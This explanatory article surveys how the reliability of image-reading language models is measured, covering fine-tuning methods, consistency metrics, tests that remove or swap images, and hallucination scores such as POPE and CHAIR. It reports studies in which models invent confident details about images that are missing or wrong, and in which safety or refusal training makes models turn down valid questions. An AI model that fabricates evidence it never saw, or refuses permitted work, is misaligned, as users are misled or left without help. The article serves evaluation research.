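# Reliability of large multimodal models: measuring gains and finding the limits of fine-tuning

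## What reliability means for a model that reads images and text

A large multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text, and answers in text. People use these models to read receipts, describe photographs, answer questions about charts and draft reports on medical scans. The answers are equally fluent whether or not the image supports them, so the wording alone is a poor guide to whether to believe them. A model's reliability is how consistently it gives correct, evidence-based answers when questions are repeated or reworded or inputs change, and how well it signals that it may be wrong. Developers often try to improve reliability by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

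### From pixels to an answer

Most current models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on running them more efficiently. The encoder, a neural network, divides the image into small squares called patches and turns each into a list of numbers describing its content. The projector, often one or two layers, converts those lists into tokens, the units a language model uses to process text. The language model takes the image tokens and the question as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

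The encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, averages neighbouring patches until 256 tokens remain, and passes these through the projector (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each token therefore represents a block of sixteen patches, 56 pixels on a side. A dose printed in small type on a photographed medicine label may take up only one or two tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses images less. Its projector merges four neighbouring features into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

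The language model cannot recover detail that the encoder has dropped. In *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) raised the maximum number of image tokens from 2,048 to 3,600 in a small test version of their Microsoft model. Its score on a test of finding small elements in high-resolution screenshots rose from 9.2 to 17.5, while its score on a test of mathematics with pictures barely changed (45.2 to 44.9). So some wrong answers that look like bad reasoning begin with detail the encoder dropped, and training the language model alone will not fix them.

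An alternative design, early fusion, uses a single network to process patches and words together from the first layer. Aneja and colleagues acknowledge that it can tie words to images more closely, but they rejected it because it needs more computing power, memory and data. The two designs can overlap. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as trained on mixed text, images and video, but still having a separate encoder that feeds tokens to the language model.

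One piece of mathematics helps with everything that follows. Write V for the image tokens, Q for the question and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is then

p(answer | V, Q) = p(y₁ | V, Q) × p(y₂ | V, Q, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, Q, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is conditioned on the image V, among other things, but the formula doesn't require the factors to change when V changes. The language model has typically trained on trillions of tokens of text before its developers attach an encoder, so after "the banana is" it will give "yellow" a high probability with any picture or with none. Each factor is also conditioned on the earlier words of the answer, so a description that has wrongly placed a scene in a kitchen makes a mention of a sink more likely in the next sentence.

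### What fine-tuning changes

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. For both Phi-4-reasoning-vision and Qwen3-VL, training began with the projector alone and then moved to all three parts together. Fine-tuning for reliability usually starts from a finished model of this kind, and it comes in three forms.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples that each contain an image, a question and a target answer, raising the probability of each token in the target. It teaches content and style together and cannot separate them, so if the targets mention details that the encoder cannot resolve, the model learns to supply details of that kind anyway.

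Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures how much this relative probability has increased compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. To reduce hallucination, a developer might pair an accurate description with one that mentions an object absent from the picture.

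In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from fixed ones. A scorer assigns each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The scorer may be a rule that checks the final answer, or a second model trained on human comparisons of answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess earns as much as the same answer read from the picture.

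Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, reduce the computing resources needed for any of the three. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and trains only those. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. Knowing that a developer used LoRA isn't enough to tell which parts of a model changed. In *GateSPINE* (2026), a system that writes reports on MRI scans of the lower spine, the language model received adapters while the image encoders were trained in full. Another developer might leave the encoder untouched, in which case fine-tuning could change how the model uses the encoder's output, but not what the encoder picks up from an image.

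### Grounding, hallucination and shifted inputs

A model hallucinates when it states something that the image or the facts do not support. An answer is grounded when it depends on what the supplied image shows. The two concepts are distinct, though easily confused. For example, a model may answer "yellow" when asked the color of a banana, without using the picture. If the banana is yellow, the model has not hallucinated, but its answer is not grounded. If the banana is green, the same habit produces a hallucination. A grounded answer can also be wrong, as when a model misreads a blurred 8 on a gas meter as a 3.

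A model can also depend too much on the image. In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) paired questions that needed only text with irrelevant pictures (random noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photographs). The answers were very sensitive to these pictures. A well-grounded model uses the picture when it is relevant to the question and otherwise ignores it.

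Fine-tuning also complicates reliability because it ties a model's behavior to a particular data set. In-distribution inputs resemble the fine-tuning data, while shifted inputs differ from it in image, wording, answer pattern or all three. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on household photographs with questions of the form "Is there a … in the picture?", and the right answer is "yes" three times out of four. An X-ray would be a shifted image, and "Name everything on the table" would be a shifted wording. Photographs for which the right answer is usually "no" would shift the answer pattern. A model that had merely learned to answer "yes" would appear to improve on held-out questions from the original set, but the shift in answer pattern would reveal the problem.

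### Why accuracy is not enough

Two models can both average 80% on a 100-question test but fail in different ways. A patterned model always fails the same 20 questions, such as those that involve reading a clock. An erratic model has an independent one-in-five chance of failing each time it is asked any question. A single run would give both models about the same score, but five runs would show the difference. The patterned model would get 80 questions right every time and 20 wrong every time. The erratic model would get only about 33 right every time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33) and would give a mixture of right and wrong answers on nearly all the others.

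Two models can both be 80% accurate when one consistently fails on certain inputs, such as clocks, and the other fails erratically. Which is better depends on what the user can do about the failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton's Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) prefer the consistent model because its owner can find the weakness, then fix it or avoid using the model on clocks. This works only once someone has found the pattern. If the erratic model's errors are independent, taking the majority of five answers raises its accuracy to about 94%, while voting doesn't help the consistent model. Either way, the user needs to know which kind of model they have, and the 80% figure doesn't show that.

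Real systems show the same gap. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models three times each as tools for automating educational assessment. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. A conventional single-run benchmark could have ranked them among the best.

Engineers have long defined reliability as repeated performance under stated conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) call a system reliable if it keeps doing its job for a given length of time under given conditions of use. They say a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a specified range of use and documented evidence. Two of their rules matter for image models because they reverse how ordinary accuracy is scored: a correct answer based on unsound reasoning counts as a failure of reasoning, and a justified refusal to answer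 counts as reliable behaviour.

### Four dimensions, and a fifth for images

Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to divide reliability into four dimensions. They had in mind agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a booking system. The dimensions also apply fairly well to questions about images, but they omit one thing, which the last row of the table adds.

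| Dimension | Question | Example with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system behave the same way when nothing has changed? | Five runs on one photograph of a gas meter give one reading |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions vary? | The reading survives a reworded question or a slightly darker photograph |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence show where failures are likely? | Confidence drops on the blurred digits |
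| Safety | How bad are the failures? | A misnamed flower against a misread dose |
| Grounding | Does the answer depend on what the image shows? | A different meter gives a different reading |

Their overall score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average would hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs. They also designed the measures to be independent of accuracy. Robustness, for instance, is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, so a system with low accuracy still scores well if its accuracy doesn't drop when conditions change.

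The boundary between consistency and robustness depends partly on how the terms are defined. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two neater terms from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is agreement across repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement across versions of a prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. Both count as consistency if the word is used broadly to mean agreement across repeated runs or across inputs with the same meaning.

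Grounding needs its own row because a model could do very well on the first three without using the image. A model that answers from the question alone can give the same answer on every run, and it looks robust because darkening or cropping the photograph doesn't change its answers. If it is right 70% of the time and states a confidence of 70%, its confidence also matches its accuracy. *Bridging Vision, Language, and Gaze for Trustworthy Foundation Models* (Wang, 2026) likewise makes groundedness one of four linked components of trustworthiness, along with stability under adaptation, faithfulness and controllability.

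### Do better models become more reliable by themselves?

In 2024, the best-known study of whether larger, more fine-tuned models are more reliable found that they were not. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 text-only models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text-editing tasks, with 15 natural phrasings of each prompt. It sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (any kind of non-answer). Larger models with more fine-tuning were correct more often, but they were also wrong more often because they had almost stopped avoiding questions.

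A hypothetical case shows how both can be true. If a model goes from 30 correct, 50 avoided and 20 wrong answers on 100 questions to 60 correct, none avoided and 40 wrong, its accuracy has doubled, but so has the number of wrong answers that somebody might believe. People did not reliably catch such errors when Zhou and colleagues asked them to check outputs. Users also could not avoid errors by asking only easy questions, because the models that solved very hard problems still failed on some simple ones. The one clear gain was in stability, as the fine-tuned models reacted less to changes in phrasing, though they remained sensitive to it in some areas.

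Nine of the fine-tuned models had exact counterparts without the extra training, so the study could separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size. The fine-tuned models avoided answering less often, but this is less of a problem than it sounds, because much of the raw models' avoidance was text that made no sense as an answer, rather than caution. When the fine-tuned models did avoid answering, they more often said that they did not know, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress.

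The study left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, which now include most of the important ones. A follow-up document by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collects examples of the same faults in OpenAI's o1-preview and other models of late 2024, but this evidence is anecdotal. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) is more informative for anyone planning to fine-tune. Training models to be friendlier raised their rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four question-answering tests.

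In the fullest study of newer models, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over the 24 months to mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, deliberately made tools fail and changed data formats. They also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

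Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The dimensions of reliability changed at different rates.

- Consistency improved little. Models that could solve a task often failed to do so on another run, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Most models coped well with tool failures and changed formats. Rewording the instructions still upset several of them, especially on GAIA.
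- Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, improved noticeably. The gain was uneven, and on τ-bench even the better models remained overconfident.
- The ability to tell which particular tasks would fail did not keep pace, and on GAIA it worsened in some recent models.
- The newest models broke the rules of their tasks much less often.

These results show that accuracy and reliability can diverge in current models, but they come from agent tasks, not image tests, and don't measure how consistently any model reads a chart. The study also used only one software set-up per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety violations.

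Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy as long as models make mistakes, because two models with equal accuracy can differ in the way the patterned and erratic models do. A model that was always right would not need the separate measurement, since it would be consistent by definition and could state full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but answer that no model has reached that point. Models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep replacing the tests that models have mastered with harder ones.

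The reply is sound, but the objection doesn't rest only on the limiting case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared successive models at the UK AI Security Institute on six benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and computer security. On all but the medical benchmark, newer models were more consistent across repeated attempts at tasks they could solve. This appears to directly contradict the Princeton result.

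Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. McFadyen and colleagues measured the share of a model's attempts that succeeded, but only on tasks it had solved at least twice. The Princeton measure of consistency covers all tasks, and it counts a task that a model fails five times out of five as perfectly consistent. If a newer model solves that task three times out of five, its consistency score drops even though the model is more capable. This may partly explain why small models did so well on that measure. The British test was also generous in letting a model submit many answers per attempt and requiring only one to be correct, so a user who gets one answer to each question should expect a lower success rate.

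More capable models are somewhat more reliable, but reliability does not rise in step with capability. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found the same pattern when it replaced single instructions with sets of slightly varied ones. Newer models were generally more reliable, but even GPT-5, the most reliable model tested, scored 18.3% lower under the stricter test. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to succeed on many variants instead of one. The models' ranking also changed, which is harder to explain by the stricter test alone. Qwen3-14B was less accurate than the larger Qwen3-32B on the original instructions but more reliable on the varied ones.

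The closest comparable evidence for models that take images is older. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 multimodal models on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy, and found only a limited correlation between general capability and trustworthiness. They then tested, on a subset of the tasks, eight published methods for making such models more trustworthy. None improved every aspect of trustworthiness. Methods for reducing hallucination did little for safety, and safety training on examples of refusals often made the model less helpful.

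## Choosing the comparison and checking that the test needs the image

"This model is more reliable than the last one" is too vague to test. A testable claim includes the range of use and the definition of failure, which Pan and colleagues ask for, as well as the model and the earlier version it is compared with. An example is the claim that, on phone photographs of supermarket receipts, the fine-tuned model reports a wrong total less often than the same model did before fine-tuning. That claim does not cover handwritten bills, or invented items in a description of the receipt. The tester also has to decide in advance whether a refusal counts as an error, because a model that refused to read half the receipts would report fewer wrong totals.

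The best comparison is the exact model from which fine-tuning began, because an older release or another company's model differs in much else besides.

### Keeping everything else the same

The tester also has to keep the prompt, decoding settings and answer format fixed, because changing any of them can considerably change the same model's score. Decoding settings include how much randomness the model uses, how long it may reason and how much it may write.

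Even small details of the prompt can affect scores. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of how models answer questions about missing images, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two medical and biological benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how answer format can affect a test with missing images. The company removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counted how often its models tried to answer anyway. Some prompts set strict rules, such as asking for only an integer, which leaves a model no way to report that the chart is missing. Under strict rules, GPT-5.1 answered 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 answered 88.8%. With looser rules, the figures were 34.1% and 54%. GPT-5.2 did worse in both formats, but loosening the rules cut the gap from 54.5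 points to about 20.

Limits on output length can do even more damage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five large models and capped the output of four at 128 tokens. One of those four, GPT-5.5, returned nothing for 38% of questions with the image and 79% without it. On MMMU-Pro, a university-level test, the five models averaged 10% with images, whereas three slightly older models in the Stanford study scored 68–81% with long reasoning switched on. The cap probably explains much of that difference.

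For the same reason, the tester should rerun the unmodified model instead of copying its published score. Suppose the published score is 68% and the fine-tuned model scores 72% with a better prompt. If the original model scores 71% with that prompt, fine-tuning added only one of the four points. Models hosted online can also change after launch. OpenAI warns that the scores it reports for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch.

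### Running every question three ways

A fair comparison can still reward the wrong thing if the test doesn't need the image. The tester can check this by running both models, original and fine-tuned, in three conditions:

1. Ask every question with its own image and record which answers are right.
2. Ask the same questions without images, changing nothing else, and score them in the same way.
3. Ask them again with a wrong image, a real one that belongs to a different question. Record how often the model still gives the original answer and how often it points out the mismatch.

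The difference between the first two accuracies is how much the image contributes to the score. The third run shows whether the model needs that particular image or just any image.

Some models require an image. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with human viewers, gave such models a plain grey image of the original size. Partly hiding the picture is not an adequate substitute. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell to near chance without images but stayed well above chance when the researchers blacked out much of the picture or mixed in heavy noise. On one benchmark, two models' accuracy fell by only about 3% when they deleted three quarters of the image tokens. The models may still have been using the picture, since the remaining quarter of a photograph may be enough to recognise a kitchen.

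Researchers also differ on whether the prompt should still refer to the missing image. The Stanford team left its prompts unchanged, so a model might be told to study a microscopy image that wasn't there. In most of *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), the prompt doesn't mention inputs the model didn't receive. An unchanged prompt is better for measuring the image's contribution, because only the image differs between runs. It also reproduces what happens when an upload fails. Removing the reference gives a fairer test of what a model can do with text, because the prompt is no longer misleading.

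In the second and third runs, a model may give a mirage answer, one that treats a missing, blank or unrelated image as if it were the evidence asked about. Ahmed and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, gave mirage answers to 74% of questions with a blank image, 24% with an image from a different field and 38% with a wrong image from the same field. A wrong image from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray, is harder to spot than a photograph of a shop and more likely to be used by accident in a hospital. The tester should check that the wrong image doesn't also show the right answer, though the team found only 2 plausible cases of this among 3,000 pairs.

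Those rates are probably too high. The team used a language model to judge which responses were mirages, and when people checked a sample, they agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts. The judge was given a description of the image each model was shown, so that an accurate description of the wrong image would not count as a mirage.

### How much of a score survives without images

In the first of the Stanford study's two main parts, Asadi and colleagues tested how often models detect that an image is missing. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include X-rays, number plates, floor plans and paintings. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The team attached no image and didn't mention its absence. GPT-5 judged the responses, counting each as a mirage answer if it neither acknowledged the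 missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirage answers more than 60% of the time on average.

The models invented specific details. For the same non-existent microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a non-existent crowd. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave mirage answers 90–100% of the time. Chat apps detected the missing image more often than the same companies' programming interfaces did, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt stated there was one attachment.

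The second part of the study measured how many benchmark questions models could answer correctly without images. The team divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage-score. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

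The mirage-score does not correct for lucky guesses. If a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly with images and 50% by guessing without them, its mirage-score is 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, even though it learned nothing from the text. Models can therefore have a high mirage-score on a test like Lan and colleagues', where they did little better than chance without images.

The team also reports that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy from adding them. Some of its counts are inconsistent with this claim. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them. This gives a mirage-score of 47%, and adding the images raised accuracy by about 37 percentage points, more than the 32% scored without them. The counts may come from a separate run.

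Telling a model that the image is missing can lower its score. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 the same questions with an added instruction saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, better with it in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers suggest that a model that assumes an image exists uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing. They tested only one model and did not examine its internal workings, so the instruction may have just made it more cautious. Either way, a tester who asks for guesses is likely to underestimate how much of a score comes from the text.

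The team removed the images from 100,000 questions in ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, and fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on them. On held-out questions, the model beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Alibaba released the base model about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training.

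This shows that the questions and answer options contain patterns that a model can learn through fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tuned an image model on the same questions could see a large gain on the held-out set even if the model learned nothing about X-rays. The result doesn't show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays, and those models didn't have the advantage of training on 100,000 questions of the same kind.

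### Removing the questions that text can answer

The Stanford team's proposed remedy, B-Clean, filters an existing benchmark for a chosen group of models:

1. Run each model on the whole benchmark without images and without mentioning their absence.
2. Remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed ones, then remove whatever else it gets right.
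4. Run all the models, with images, on the remaining questions.

The team applied this procedure to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, skipping the third step. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark, leaving 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in the medical test MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

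B-Clean discards many sound questions because models sometimes guess correctly. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). In a test with five models, Ahmed and colleagues found that the rule flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% it would have flagged if the models had guessed at random. The high removal rates are therefore weak evidence that the text reveals the answers. For open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the rule flagged only 17.5%.

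Every model has already answered the remaining questions wrongly from the text alone, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, not chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, perhaps because it often repeated its wrong answer when it had the image. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores only allow comparisons among the models used in the cleaning. For a test of fine-tuning, those models should include both the original and the fine-tuned one. If only the original is used, the test will keep any questions that the fine-tuned model alone has learned to answer without the image.

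*HumanVQA* uses a less strict alternative, which rescores each model on only the questions it missed without the image. That left 317 to 498 of the 960 questions per model. This method keeps more questions, but the models are then scored on different sets.

### Results on newer models

Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions, with and without images, to their five models, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. How much the image contributed varied greatly with the kind of question.

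| Test | Without image | With image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% | 77 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 34% | 88% | 54 |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| Expert medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% | 1 |

The short output cap affects these figures, and GPT-5.5 contributed few questions to them because it often returned empty responses. The difference between the tests is still large enough to matter. A developer can learn a good deal about image use from a gain on scanned documents, but very little from a gain on MedXpertQA-MM under these settings.

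*HumanVQA* tested models ranging from older open ones to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their accuracy was 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. Accuracy varied much less without the image, so most of the differences between the models came from how they used the image.

Newer models still vary in whether they detect that an image is missing. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of a scene, reports how often models explicitly refused to answer without images. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Google's Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 object-counting questions. A test with only the spatial questions would have suggested that Gemma reliably detects a missing image.

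### Reading a gain after fine-tuning

Suppose a developer runs a model before and after fine-tuning and gets these results:

| | With images | Without images | Image's contribution | Mirage-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 52% | 18 points | 74% |
| After | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 78% |

Accuracy with images rose by 4 points, but accuracy without them rose by 6, more than enough to account for the whole gain. The image's contribution therefore fell from 18 points to 16. The model now answers more of these questions correctly, but the developer has no evidence that it reads images better.

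These results also don't show that the model has become worse at reading images. Without the image, it got 48 of every 100 questions wrong before fine-tuning and 42 after. If adding the image never turned a right answer into a wrong one, it corrected 18 of the 48 before (37.5%) and 16 of the 42 after (38.1%), which is practically the same share. But a contribution of 18 points could also mean that the image corrected 25 answers and spoiled 7, so the developer should keep the result for each question as well as the averages.

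Ordinary fine-tuning can raise accuracy while making a model much less likely to flag a missing image. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with their proper images, its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its rate of mirage answers on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Answer format may again be part of the reason, because the target answers were typically about three tokens long and left no room to express doubt. Telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%. Adding blank and wrong images to the training set, with refusals as the target answers, can lower the rate, but the model then also refuses to answer some valid questions.

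Their mathematical argument explains why training doesn't prevent this. Standard training minimises a loss that measures how improbable the model considers the right answers. Write A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the image, and let H be the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly

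H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. For a yes/no question, the image can add up to 1 bit if the text makes both answers equally likely, but at most 0.47 bits if the text makes "yes" 90% likely. The better the questions in a fine-tuning set predict the answers, the less the model gains by learning to use the image. The equation concerns ideal models and doesn't predict how often a real one will give a mirage answer.

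### When the answer was available from both

The no-image control shows which questions a model can answer from the text alone, but not whether it used the image when it had one. In the worked example, the original model answered 52% of questions correctly without images. It may still have used the image for all of those questions when images were provided, so subtracting the no-image accuracy from the accuracy with images can understate how often the model used them.

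The tester can learn more by editing the image so that the right answer changes. Lan and colleagues took photographs containing a particular object, replaced it with something unrelated and asked whether the original object was there. The right answer was now "no", but the six models still said "yes" 27–63% of the time. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses 452 pictures with an essential part of an object edited out. Nine recent models correctly reported the part as not visible only 39.6–70.1% of the time, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash highest at 70.1%. All nine scored at least 94.2% on the unedited pictures, so they understood the question and could recognise the part when it was there.

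Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the problem inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model without the image said it needed one. They then trained simple classifiers called probes to predict the label from the model's internal activity while it had the image. On questions about radiology images, probes that used the activity between layers were right 72–75% of the time. Probes that used the difference between activity with and without the image were right 96–97% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because the labels came from the same comparison.

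Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that a model gives mirage answers either because it relies on patterns in the text or because it forms a false internal representation of an image and answers from that. In Ovis, the text of the radiology questions made the right answer less probable on average, yet the models still gave mirage answers, which is hard to explain by textual clues alone. If the second cause is real, cleaning a benchmark's text as B-Clean does would not remove it. The researchers call their proposal a hypothesis because they did not alter the internal activity to see whether the answers changed. Their labels also share a weakness with the no-image control, because a model that uses the image may give the same answer as one that ignores it.

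## Scoring invented objects and details

Once a test is known to need the image, the tester has to decide which errors to count. *Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, 2025) separates three kinds of visual error. A model may name an object that isn't there, give a real object the wrong attribute (such as its colour or number), or misstate how two real objects relate. Some statements fit none of these because the image neither supports nor contradicts them, such as a claim that a man photographed walking down a street is heading to work. People disagree about whether such statements are hallucinations, so most tests cover only what anyone can check by looking.

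The oldest tests count only objects. Researchers still use them, as *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) did in September.

### Yes/no questions about objects

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks "Is there a … in the image?" Its best-known form uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people labelled 80 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects it contains and three about absent ones. There are three versions of the test, which share the same 1,500 "yes" questions and differ in how they choose the absent objects:

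- The random version picks any absent objects.
- The popular version picks the objects that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this photograph.
- The adversarial version picks absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the photograph, such as a chair when there is a dining table.

The popular and adversarial versions are harder because models tend to invent what appeared often in their training data. In descriptions by four early models, roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original study, answered correctly 88.7% of the time on the random version, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one.

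The scores come from three counts. True positives (TP) are present objects that the model labels as present, false positives (FP) are absent objects that it labels as present, and false negatives (FN) are present objects that it labels as absent.

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

yes-rate = (TP + FP) ÷ all questions

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of objects in the image that it confirms. F1, POPE's main score, combines the two and is low if either is low.

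F1 is much higher for a model that always answers "yes" than for one that always answers "no", although both are right half the time. Always answering "yes" gives 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no false negatives, for an F1 of 66.7%. Always answering "no" gives an F1 of zero. One early model, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions and scored 66.67%. An F1 in the high sixties may therefore mean that a model ignored the picture. The yes-rate reveals this, since it should be close to 50% when half the right answers are "yes".

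Li, Du and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than scoring descriptions. They tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA, another early model, and its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time on the standard wording, and a model that almost always answers "yes" will score about 67% whatever the wording.

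### Counting objects in descriptions

For free descriptions, the usual measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has two forms:

CHAIR-i = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR-s = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

One example is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph with no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIR-i is 33%, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated under CHAIR-s.

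A program finds the objects mentioned in a model's description by matching words against a list of synonyms for the 80 MSCOCO categories, so that "player" counts as a person and "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. It then compares them with both the object labels and the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. It uses both because the labels include only dining tables, while people call many other things tables, and because captions leave out much of what is in a scene. It doesn't count invented objects outside the 80 categories, such as lamps.

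CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. When Li, Du and colleagues changed "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR-s rose from 25.4% to 76.8%, and its captions became nearly three times as long. Two other models swapped ranks on CHAIR-i. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, which it calls standard practice, so its scores aren't comparable with those from short captions.

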